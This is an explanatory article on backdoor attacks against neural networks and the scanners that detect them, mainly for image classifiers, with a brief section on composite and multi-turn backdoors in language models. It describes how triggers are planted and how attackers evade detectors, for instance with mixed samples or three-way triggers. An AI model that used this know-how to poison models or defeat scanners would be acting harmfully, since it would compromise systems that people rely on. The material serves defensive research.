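# Detecting composite backdoors by comparing the internal features of inverted triggers and natural inputs

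## Backdoored image classifiers and how scanners search for triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular trigger is present. In image recognition, the trigger may be a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary things, such as two particular people in one picture, and has no fixed appearance. Most backdoor scanners look for small patterns, so they tend to miss composite backdoors. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) also searches for a pattern, but then compares the internal features behind the pattern's effect with the features that separate the natural classes.

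### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier assigns a picture, given as an array of pixel values, to one of a fixed list of classes. The picture passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a hidden layer has many channels, and each channel outputs a feature map, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to things like a beak or a wheel, though many channels have no such clear meaning.

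The last layer produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. In the notation of Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, $z(x,\theta)$ stands for the logits that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an image $x$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$f(x,\theta)_i = \frac{e^{z(x,\theta)_i}}{\sum_j e^{z(x,\theta)_j}}$$

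The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels in the training set.

This procedure doesn't check that the labels are true, and the simplest backdoor attack, BadNets, relies on that. The attacker picks a target class and a pattern, stamps the pattern onto a random subset of the training images, relabels those images as the target class, and trains as usual. The model learns the normal task from the untouched images and learns to associate the pattern with the target class from the stamped ones. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the attack on four tasks, from handwritten digits to faces, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image and altering 10% to 20% of the training data. The attack success rate, which is the share of stamped test images classified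 as the target class, was above 97% in every task. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.62 percentage points in the worst case and hardly at all in the others, so an ordinary accuracy test would give a buyer little reason for suspicion.

The resulting model is called backdoored, and a model without a backdoor is called clean. In a universal backdoor, the trigger makes the model classify images of any class as the target class, T. A label-specific backdoor works only on images of one victim class, V.

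### The scanning task and how to score it

A scanner has to decide whether a model is backdoored or clean using only the model, with all its weights, and a few clean images of each class. The defender has no images that contain a trigger and does not know whether one exists. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20 clean images per class. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, the later paper on Ex-Ray, give ten as a typical number.

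Researchers test scanners on collections of models whose status they already know. A true positive is a backdoored model that the scanner flags, and a false positive is a clean model that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all models that get the right verdict. This number depends heavily on the mix of models in the collection, so it helps to have a second one. Youden's J, which Berta and colleagues use, is

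$$J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of clean models that it passes. Suppose a collection has 20 backdoored models and 80 clean ones, and a scanner flags 15 of the backdoored models and 8 of the clean ones. Its TPR is 15/20 = 0.75 and its TNR is 72/80 = 0.90. Accuracy is 87% and J is 0.65. A program that called every model clean would still reach 80% accuracy on this collection, but its J would be 0, the value for guessing. A perfect scanner has a J of 1.

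### Trigger inversion

Since the defender does not have the trigger, many scanners try to construct one. They use optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes the classifier assign many samples of one class to another. This search is called trigger inversion, and the resulting pattern is called an inverted trigger. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, is the standard example, and later scanners reuse much of its method.

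The search relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to the target class. In a clean model, a pattern that makes every cat picture classify as "bird" has to contain many bird features. In a backdoored model with bird as the target class, the attacker's small square is enough. So if one class can be reached with a much smaller pattern than all the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

To measure this, Neural Cleanse takes one class $t$ and treats it as the suspected target. It describes a candidate trigger by two arrays: a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a pixel mask $m$, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

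$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$. Where the pixel mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. In between, the two blend. An attacker has no particular need for half-transparent pixels, but they let the optimiser change the pixel mask in small steps by following gradients. The search then solves

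$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the available clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when stamped images land in class $t$. The second is the sum of the pixel mask's entries, its L1 norm, which serves as the size of the trigger. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger still moves more than 99% of the images. What remains is a contest to get the same effect from as few pixels as possible.

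The scanner repeats this for every class and then looks for an outlier among the sizes of the inverted triggers. It takes the median size, measures how far each size lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A class's anomaly index is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD, where the constant puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its trigger is unusually small. For example, if seven classes have inverted triggers of sizes 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the median is 95 and the MAD is 10. The class with size 20 gets an index of 75/14.8, or about 5, while the class with size 80 gets about 1.

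This worked well in the original experiments, where all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. However, the inverted trigger may differ from the attacker's, because the search returns the smallest working pattern it can find, regardless of why it works. In one face-recognition model, the planted trigger had a size of 3,481, while Neural Cleanse found a pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image that had the same effect.

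*ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines a network's internal neurons, on the reasoning that a reliable trigger must act through some neuron that raises the target class's score. The scanner runs a clean image through the model, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records the output scores. In the paper's worked example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image, and the score for "car" rises sharply when the scanner sets it to about 70. A neuron becomes a suspect if it raises the same class on images of all the other classes, and raises it well above the runner-up class. For each of the top ten suspects, ABS searches for an input pattern that strongly activates the neuron, disturbs its neighbours as little as possible, and stays within a size limit, by default 6% of the image. It then tests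 whether the pattern makes the model assign the target class to clean images that the search did not use. The procedure needs only one image per class, but it assumes that a single neuron can reveal the backdoor.

K-Arm shortens the search for triggers. A model with N classes has N possible universal backdoors and N(N−1) possible label-specific ones, so a 23-class model requires 529 separate optimisations. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model of that size in 15 hours. K-Arm treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a budget among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate target, or pair of victim and target, is an "arm". K-Arm first discards arms whose target class does not score fairly high on clean images, on the assumption that training on stamped images raises that score. It gives each remaining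 arm two short rounds of optimisation, then works on one arm at a time. About 70% of the time it picks the arm whose trigger is smallest or has been shrinking fastest. Otherwise it picks one at random, so that it also tries arms whose triggers shrink slowly at first. The search stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time, and K-Arm classifies the model as backdoored if the smallest trigger is below a fixed threshold.

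### Small triggers in clean models

All three scanners assume that an injected trigger is unusually small. Neural Cleanse needs it to be smaller than the patterns for other classes, K-Arm needs it to be under a size threshold, and ABS needs it to be within a size limit. The usual justification is that a large trigger would be easy to notice.

Stealth is a fairly weak reason to assume that triggers are small. Liu and colleagues pointed out in the ABS paper that nobody sees the trigger until the attack takes place, and by then stealth may matter little. In their tests on one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoored model when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. They say that ABS works regardless of trigger size, but this holds only when the limit on the size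 of the recovered pattern is high enough. With the limit at 6% and a planted trigger covering 14% of the image, the pattern that ABS recovered changed the predicted class of only 33% of test images. Raising the limit to 14% increased this to 85%.

The trouble with raising the limit is that clean models have triggers too. Liu and colleagues found one in a clean model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch of 25×25 pixels containing something like the eye and beak of a junco (a small American songbird), placed in the top-left corner of the hummingbird images, makes the model classify 78% of them as juncos. On the usual 224×224 input, the patch covers a little over 1% of the picture, about the same share as the white square that Wang and colleagues planted on purpose.

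A natural trigger makes a model assign images to a target class because it contains real features of that class, whereas an injected trigger works because an attacker trained the model to respond to it. An optimiser that uses only a pattern's size and its effect on the output can fail to distinguish the two.

Natural triggers are not rare. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and Liu and colleagues found that ABS could extract antler-like patterns from clean models that caused up to about 80% of other images to be classified as deer. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a Neural Cleanse pattern for the airplane class that resembles an airplane. Natural triggers can also hide a real backdoor. When the ABS team planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for the airplane class, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and something like a wing in the other 40%, depending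 on the random starting point.

The right response to a scanner's alarm depends on whether the trigger is natural or injected. Any model that can tell juncos from hummingbirds may have a natural trigger, because the two birds look alike, and Liu and colleagues argue that neither the model nor its maker is to blame for it. A user can keep using such a model with some care, but a model with an injected trigger should be discarded or repaired.

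K-Arm partly addresses this problem. If two classes are naturally similar, a small pattern should exist in both directions, from junco to hummingbird and from hummingbird to junco. An injected backdoor usually runs only from V to T. K-Arm therefore optimises triggers in both directions and favours pairs where the trigger from V to T is much easier to shrink than the one from T to V. Shen and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on one large set of test models. But K-Arm still compares trigger sizes, and they exclude large triggers, including those in composite attacks, from the method's scope.

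The problem gets worse with large triggers. Liu and colleagues give an extreme case: if part of an image from class T replaces 80% of any picture, a good classifier will very likely, and correctly, answer T. As the size limit rises from 25 pixels toward that extreme, natural triggers come to exist for a great many pairs of classes. The Ex-Ray team let ABS search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, and it flagged over 400 of 552 clean models. They chose that limit to match the largest polygon triggers in one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. A lower limit would have spared many of the clean models but missed the largest injected triggers. Composite triggers can be as large as a second person in the photograph, so finding them this way requires a high limit, which produces more false alarms.

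## Composite attacks and other backdoors triggered by meaningful content

*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the composite attack with an example from face recognition. The backdoored model identifies people correctly in ordinary photographs, including A and B when they appear separately. When A and B appear in the same photograph, the model identifies them as C, a third person. This works with any photographs of A and B. If the model controlled the door of a building, A and B could get in as C by standing in front of the camera together.

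Attackers could already use a face as a trigger by pasting one fixed picture of a person onto the training images. That picture is still a patch, and a model trained on a frontal view may not respond to the same person in profile. In a composite attack, the model is trained on many different pictures of two people, and the trigger is the presence of both. This trigger has no natural size limit, because a face-recognition model is supposed to process faces. Someone who inspects a suspicious photograph by hand will find nothing out of place.

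When a picture contains both person A and person B, a clean model already produces high logits for both, even though it outputs only one name. The features of both people are therefore already active inside the network, and the attacker only has to link the combination to a new label.

Lin and colleagues tested two versions. In the "trigger-only" version, the picture contains just A and B. In the "trigger+other" version, A and B appear in the background of a picture of a fourth person, and the model outputs C instead of that person's label. The second version is closer to an ordinary universal backdoor, since the pair can be added to anyone's photograph as a trigger.

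### Why the model must not learn the cut edges

The poisoned samples are pictures that contain features of both A and B but are labeled C. Face datasets rarely include photographs of two chosen people together, so Lin and colleagues combined a photograph of A with one of B. For CIFAR-10, where the object fills nearly the whole image, they joined half of one picture to half of another. Both methods leave a visible edge where the two parts meet.

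That edge is a problem for the attacker. It appears in every poisoned sample and in no normal image, so it predicts the label C perfectly, and it is much easier to learn than the joint presence of two people. A model that learns the edge has a patch-like backdoor that ordinary scanners can find.

In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor was supposed to make the model classify an image combining an airplane and a car as a bird. Without any countermeasure, the attack success rate was 98.4%. ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons, recovered a trigger that was a straight line like the one between the two halves of the combined image. Adding this line made the model assign every test image to the target class, giving an ABS score of 1.0. The model had apparently learned mostly the line and little about airplanes and cars.

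Lin and colleagues solved this with mixed samples. A mixed sample combines two pictures of the same class in the same way and keeps that class as its label, so two photographs of A make a picture that has an edge but is still labelled A. Since the training set contains such pictures for every class, the edge no longer predicts the label. The poisoned samples still differ from the mixed ones because they contain two different classes. With mixed samples in the training set, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.8% and the ABS score fell to 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 of a clean model.

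The balance of the training data also matters. When the researchers removed the normal images and kept only mixed and poisoned ones, ABS caught the model again. This time it found no patch, but it found an image filter (a change applied to the whole picture, which ABS also searches for) with a score of 1.0. Older scanners can therefore detect a composite backdoor if a careless attacker leaves such by-products, but a detector also has to work on models from careful attackers.

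### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues attacked four classifiers, which give one answer per input, and three object detectors, which draw labeled boxes around the things in a picture.

| Task | Example of a trigger and its result | Normal performance, clean → backdoored | Attack success, trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | airplane + car → bird | 82.7% → 82.4% | 80.8% |
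| Traffic signs | two chosen signs → a third | 94.5% → 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | persons A + B → person C | 99.7% → 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics | sports + world news → business | 89.7% → 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Object detection (COCO) | person holding an umbrella overhead → traffic light | 0.568 → 0.567 | 0.721 |
| Object detection (VOC) | chair + dining table → bicycle | 0.737 → 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | keyboard + mouse → toaster | 0.646 → 0.632 | 0.536 |

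They summarise this as an average success rate of 76.5% and an average loss of normal performance of 0.5 percentage points. The first average mixes two quantities. The classifiers' figures are the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, while the object detectors' figures are mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted boxes and labels match the right ones. (Each detector figure is also an average over two or three triggers.) The four classifiers alone average about 85%. That is clearly lower than the 97% or more that Wang and colleagues got with a white square, so the backdoor is less reliable with the more natural trigger.

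The "trigger+other" version was possible only for faces and news topics. It succeeded 81.7% of the time for faces and 84.1% for news topics, a little less often than the trigger alone, because the features of the original class still make the model more likely to give the right answer.

The researchers combined the test faces in the table by the same method as the training faces, so those results don't show whether the backdoor works on more natural images. When they composed 18 face pictures by hand in an image editor, the attack worked on 15. They also triggered the umbrella backdoor with a few photographs they had taken of a person under an umbrella, and the news-topic backdoor with hand-written sentences that change the subject with a phrase like "by the way". These tests were small, but they suggest that the models had learned the combination of contents.

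The object detectors show how specific a composition rule can be. The umbrella has to be above the person, overlap with them, and have a plausible relative size. A picture with people and an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead gets the normal labels. Natural triggers can also occur by chance, which is a drawback for the attacker. People often hold umbrellas over their heads, so this backdoor will go off without any attacker present, and a tester looking at rainy street scenes could notice the phantom traffic lights. The overall performance score is little help in finding the backdoor because it hardly changed. Two particular people appear together in a photograph much less often, so a backdoor triggered by them could stay unnoticed for a long time.

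Lin and colleagues also tested the attack on face verification, in which a model turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares embeddings to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time. In the backdoored model, the embedding of a picture with both A and B was close to the embeddings of C, while the embeddings of A and B were unusually far apart. The backdoor therefore changed the model's internal features, even though it used no new visual pattern.

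### Why Neural Cleanse and ABS miss the backdoor

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model an anomaly index of 1.26 and the clean one 1.37, both below its threshold of 2. For traffic signs, the figures were 1.60 and 1.57. The face model has 1,283 classes, and Neural Cleanse hadn't finished scanning it after four days. Lin and colleagues could run ABS only on CIFAR-10, the only dataset the available program supported. ABS scored the backdoored model 0.22 and the clean one 0.24, whereas a typical patch backdoor scores above 0.9.

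According to the paper, neither scanner could detect any of the injected backdoors. The team tested Neural Cleanse on two tasks and ABS on one, with few models in each. The result is still believable, partly because two of the paper's four authors, Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang, had helped create ABS and knew how it worked, and partly because the team examined why the scanners failed.

Lin and colleagues describe the backdoor with a map of the model's decisions. In a clean model, the region of pictures labeled A borders the region labeled B. In the backdoored model, the space between them belongs to C. They call this an XOR-like condition. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true, and here the model answers A or B when exactly one of the two people is present. The rule for answering C is closer to "and", because it requires both people. Both inputs to this rule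 are features the model needed anyway, which matters for detection.

A toy calculation shows why this defeats the scanners. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the features of persons A and B appear in a picture, with 1 for a person in full view, and suppose that the logits are

$$z_A = 2a, \qquad z_B = 2b, \qquad z_C = 1.5(a+b) - 0.5$$

A picture of A alone has $a=1$ and $b=0$. The logits are then 2, 0 and 1, so the model answers A. When both people are in the picture, the logits are 2, 2 and 2.5, so the model answers C.

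Suppose that ABS examines the neuron that carries $a$, using a picture of a fourth person, D, whose own logit is 2. As ABS increases the neuron's activation, C's logit rises, but $1.5a - 0.5$ is always less than $2a$, so A's logit stays above C's at every setting. The neuron looks like an ordinary detector of person A. ABS needs a neuron that lifts the target class well above all others by itself, and this model has none. Lin and colleagues saw the same thing in their real networks when they measured how much the trigger raised the highest activation in each hidden layer. A patch trigger raised it a great deal, but the composite trigger caused no obvious increase.

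Neural Cleanse has a different problem. To move the picture of D to C, a pattern must push $z_C$ above 2. If it adds both people equally, each has to reach more than 80% of full strength, so the pattern has to show most of both A's and B's faces. A pattern that draws C's face may be just as small. The shortcut that the scanner relies on doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues tracked the size of the smallest trigger during the search. In a model with a patch backdoor, it soon fell sharply, but in the composite model it stayed close to the size found in a clean model throughout. They found the same in ten more models.

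The toy model also shows that a scanner might do better if it starts its search from pictures of A, which already contain half the trigger. The pattern then has to supply only $b$, and about two thirds of full strength is enough. A search from one particular class to another can therefore find a pattern that looks like person B and moves pictures of A to C. This pattern is still large, and a clean model may have equally large ones between the same classes, so size alone would not reveal the backdoor. The pattern's content could reveal it, because the pattern would have the features of B, whereas a natural trigger would have those of C.

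### The pair-mixing defence

Lin and colleagues also proposed a detector that doesn't search for a trigger. The defender combines two random clean pictures, runs the model on the result, and repeats this many times across all the classes. For each class, the defender then counts how often the model predicted each possible label when one of the two pictures came from that class. The researchers call these counts the global prediction frequency.

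In the CIFAR-10 example, the model's most frequent answer for combinations that include an airplane is "airplane", as expected, but the second most frequent is "bird". For combinations that include a car, the most frequent answers are "car" and then "bird". From this, the defender can infer the rule that airplanes and cars together produce birds. Clean models also yield a few such rules, but they are much weaker. The method converts the differences in frequency into a single number for each model, the rule intensity, and classifies the model as backdoored if the number is high.

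A clear threshold separated six backdoored CIFAR-10 models from four clean ones. With the full validation set, the method also detected all the backdoored models from the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, including those that ABS had missed. However, the separation is a lenient test because the researchers would set the threshold using the same ten models.

They list three limits themselves:

- **Cost.** The defence couldn't handle the face model, where it would have needed more than 11 hours. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but 1,283 classes form 822,403.
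- **Knowledge of the attacker's method.** The defender must combine pictures in the way the attacker did, at least for small or complicated images. In one test, the rule intensity was high when the defender cut the pictures in the matching shape and low when the defender cut them diagonally. A buyer who receives only the finished model has no means of knowing the right shape.
- **Pairs only.** The method does not look for triggers made of three or more classes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with their size. The face model has about 351 million possible triples.

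The last limit is practical, since an attacker who expects a pairwise test can add a third person to the trigger. Larger combinations still work: in the face model, the success rate was 86.3% with two people, 85.0% with three and 83.6% with four.

### Composite triggers in language models

Researchers have applied the idea to language models, though mostly with inserted words rather than meaningful content. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes triggers made of ordinary words joined by "and", "or" or "xor", so that a single common word won't set off the backdoor by accident. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one trigger word in the instruction part of a prompt and another in the input part. One of their models, which sorted messages by emotion, gave the attacker's answer every time both words were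 in place, and at most about 2% of the time when one was missing or misplaced. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this attack as syntactic, in contrast to attacks triggered by what a text is about. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, split the trigger between two turns of a conversation and reached a success rate above 99%. The attack most similar to the face example is by Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, and its trigger is a pair of topics. The backdoored model answered a harmful question about drugs if the user had asked about robbery in an earlier turn, and the method succeeded over 90% of the time on the chat model Vicuna-7B. More recent attacks combine content with the form of the conversation. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) requires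 a particular token and a minimum prompt length, and *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) can require certain content at a certain turn. Scanners for image classifiers don't transfer easily to these models. Trigger inversion needs a target output, and Tong and colleagues argue that it can't be applied to generated text because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

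### Three kinds of semantic backdoor

Many researchers classify composite attacks as semantic backdoors, but "semantic backdoor" covers attacks that differ in ways that affect detection. Three kinds are relevant here.

| | Composite | Rare feature | Foreign category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Persons A and B together, read as C | Green cars, read as frogs | Fruit, read as a horse |
| Is there a victim class? | Yes: A or B, or any class if the pair is in the background | Yes: cars | No: fruit is not one of the model's classes |
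| Does the attacker alter inputs? | Usually in training, not necessarily in use | No, only the training labels | No, the attacker adds unaltered pictures from elsewhere |
| Do the trigger's features belong to a known class? | Yes, to A and B | In part: the car does, but its colour is not a class | No |

The rare-feature attack is the oldest of these. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) defined a semantic backdoor in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* as one that makes a model give the attacker's answer on unmodified digital inputs. They studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results, so a single malicious participant can tamper with everyone's model. They picked 30 CIFAR-10 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes, and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. The attacker trained the model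 to classify such cars as birds. The success rate was close to 100% right after the attack, but the test for each feature used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three pictures, so it is weak evidence about green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain why an attacker would want a semantic backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign but has no access to the pictures the cars take. With other methods, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards. With a semantic backdoor, every car with the model misreads the advertisement on unaltered billboards. The attacker can also control when the backdoor goes off by choosing a feature that nobody else has, such as an unusual hat.

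*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of green cars labelled as frogs. In the paper's definition, the trigger is a natural feature, and the attacker changes the labels of a few training images but does not alter any images, in training or later. The feature should be rare, since otherwise the wrong labels would reduce the model's normal accuracy. One of the paper's models classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3, with an attack success rate of 98.3% and an accuracy of 98.2% on clean inputs.

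Internally, this resembles a composite attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that neurons for "green" and neurons for "wheels" together push the model toward "frog", though neither would be a problem alone. But green has no class of its own, so a defender can't collect clean examples of it to combine with cars, as the pair-mixing defence would require. Many real frogs are also green, so part of the trigger may coincide with a feature that the model rightly uses to recognise frogs. This is less of a concern when the target class is birds.

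Berta and colleagues call composite attacks a form of semantic backdoor, while Sun and colleagues keep the two separate because Lin and colleagues had to manipulate the training images. Lin and colleagues did so for their face and CIFAR-10 models, but they also trained an umbrella backdoor entirely on natural photographs of people with umbrellas. This backdoor seems to be semantic by Sun and colleagues' criterion, and it worked slightly better than the version with combined pictures (0.769 against 0.727).

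Other papers define semantic triggers differently. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) contrasts artificial triggers, such as a white square, with semantic ones that use natural features of the input. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to people in existing photographs and calls the result semantics-based, even though the attacker has altered the picture. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the trigger can be the presence of a concept such as "dog", or a combination of concepts that normally indicates a cat, with no change to the pixels. A claim that a method detects semantic backdoors therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these kinds of trigger it was tested on.

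Berta and colleagues study the foreign-category attack, in which the attacker takes pictures of something outside the model's task and adds them to the training set under one of the existing labels. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, the class "horse" also contains fruit and vegetables. Such pictures are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that the clean training data includes nothing of their kind. The attacker has good reason to choose pictures that differ greatly from the normal classes, because an overlap would harm the model's ordinary performance.

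Errors are harder to define here, because a clean CIFAR-10 model has no correct answer for a banana. Its softmax output still assigns the picture to one of ten classes, so pictures from some foreign categories regularly end up in the same class without any attack. Berta and colleagues call these unintended semantic backdoors. To avoid counting them as attacks, they excluded the foreign category that a clean model most often assigned to the attacked class. With the remaining categories, the average success rate was about 90% on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet, while clean models assigned the same pictures to the attacked class only at the rate of chance. They also trained face recognition models on 100 people and added a stranger's photographs to one person's class. The models identified the stranger as that person 96% of the time.

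As a side effect of the attack, many of the backdoored models also assigned foreign pictures that the attacker had never used to the attacked class, which became something like a general class for unfamiliar things. A scanner could perhaps use this, but ordinary trigger inversion does not look for it. The search starts with pictures of a known class. With green cars, or with A and B, those pictures already contain part of what sets off the backdoor. Pictures of cats or trucks contain no part of a banana, and the search can turn them into horses without ever producing anything like fruit.

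## Finding the features that separate two sets of inputs

Large triggers exist in clean models as well as backdoored ones, so a scanner for composite backdoors needs a criterion other than trigger size. Ex-Ray (Liu et al., 2022) examines the features that a trigger uses. It is based on the observation that backdoors push inputs into the target class using features that do not belong to that class. In the paper's example of a composite attack, a model classifies a picture of a cat as a bird when a butterfly also appears in it. The combination of cat and butterfly features causes this classification, without any bird features. In a clean model, a trigger should instead use the features that distinguish the original class from the target class. This distinction doesn't depend on the trigger being small or always looking the same, so in principle it applies to a second person in a photograph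 as well as to a white square.

In the 2021 preprint, Liu and colleagues presented Ex-Ray as an add-on that removes false alarms raised by an upstream scanner, the program that supplies the inverted triggers (such as ABS). When the scanner flags a model, Ex-Ray clears it if all its triggers turn out to be natural. They mentioned composite attacks as an area where the method showed potential. The 2022 paper makes detecting these attacks a main purpose and presents Ex-Ray as a detector of large and complex triggers.

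Both versions use the same equations and optimiser, but comparing features matters more in the second, because an upstream scanner with a size limit high enough for composite triggers may flag every model. In the preprint's composite test, ABS could use up to 600 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and it flagged all 25 models, including the 20 clean ones, so any improvement in accuracy had to come from comparing features.

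### Why a direct comparison fails

The simplest way to compare features would be to average each feature map separately over the target-class pictures and the victim pictures with the trigger, then measure the distance between the two sets of averages. This distance should be small for a natural trigger.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two models from round 2 of the TrojAI competition, which classify synthetic traffic signs. Model #7 has a backdoor triggered by a purple polygon. Model #123 is clean, but two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre, and ABS found a natural trigger between them. The distance was 0.59 for the backdoored model and 0.74 for the clean one, but a detector would need the backdoored model to have the larger distance. The team then ranked the feature maps by importance using DeepLift, which estimates how much each neuron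 contributes to an output, and kept only the top 10%. This changed the distances to 0.22 for the backdoored model and 0.21 for the clean one.

A plain distance counts every difference between the pictures, including those that don't affect the model's classification. DeepLift finds features that matter to a class, but these may not distinguish it from a similar class. In model #123, for instance, blueness and eight sides matter to both octagons, and only the symbol separates them. Ex-Ray therefore uses symmetric feature differencing to find the features that make the model classify two sets of pictures differently. It compares victim pictures with target pictures, then victim pictures with and without the trigger, and checks how much the two resulting sets of features overlap.

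### Exchanging features between two pictures

The procedure splits the network at one hidden layer. The function $g$ computes everything up to that layer, and $h$ computes the rest, so that the whole model is

$$F(x) = h(g(x))$$

If the layer has $n$ channels, $g(x)$ consists of $n$ feature maps. Let $x_v$ be a picture of class V and $x_t$ a picture of class T. The mask $M$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature map, where 1 means "exchange this map" and 0 means "leave it". A mask has to satisfy two conditions:

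$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot M + g(x_t)\cdot(1-M)\big) = V$$

$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot(1-M) + g(x_t)\cdot M\big) = T$$

The first condition replaces the feature maps of the class T picture with those of the class V picture only where the mask is 1, and the model must output V. The second condition replaces the same maps in the class V picture with those from the class T picture, and the model must output T. The procedure looks for the mask that satisfies both conditions while exchanging the fewest maps.

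A mask whose entries are all 1 satisfies the conditions if the model classifies both pictures as expected, because it swaps all of their features at that layer and therefore swaps the model's outputs. When one of the pictures is a victim picture with a trigger, the trigger has to work on it. This mask doesn't identify which features separate the classes, so the conditions also require $M$ to be as small as possible.

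Liu and colleagues take this requirement from the philosopher David Lewis's work on causation. In Lewis's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if two conditions hold: *e* would occur if *c* occurred, and *e* would not occur if *c* did not occur. Here, *c* is the exchange of certain features and *e* is the exchange of the model's answers. The two equations express the first condition, and the small mask is meant to express the second. Suppose a face-recognition model tells persons A and B apart by their noses. Exchanging both noses and mouths would swap the model's answers, but exchanging only the noses would too, so the mask should not include the mouths.

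*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, related method for explaining a model's decisions to people. It splits a network in the same way and looks for the fewest pieces of one image's internal representation that must replace pieces of another's to change the answer. Given pictures of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method selected the beaks. It works in one direction only, and it exchanges all channels at selected grid positions, while Ex-Ray exchanges selected channels at all positions. Exchanging channels suits a comparison between many pictures, because a beak can be anywhere in the image while the channels that respond to it stay the same. Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for not comparing pixels, since the same object rarely lines up from one picture to the next.

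The layer must come late enough in the network for its feature maps to represent more than edges and colours. The second-last convolutional layer gave the best results. On the TrojAI round 2 models with polygon triggers, ABS with Ex-Ray was 88.3% accurate using that layer, compared with 86.1% using a middle layer and 83.0% using the last convolutional layer.

### An example with four features

Suppose the layer has only four features, each a single number, and the rest of the model computes the score

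$$s = -2f_1 + 3f_2 + 0f_3 + 4f_4 - 0.5$$

The model outputs T if the score is positive and V if it is negative. A typical picture of class V has the features (1, 0, 1, 0), and a typical picture of class T has (0, 1, 1, 0).

| Input | Features | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V picture | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −2.5 | V |
| T picture | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | T |
| V picture with $f_2$ from T | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | T |
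| T picture with $f_2$ from V | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | V |
| V picture with $f_1$ from T | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | V |
| T picture with $f_1$ from V | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | T |
| V picture with injected trigger | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1.5 | T |
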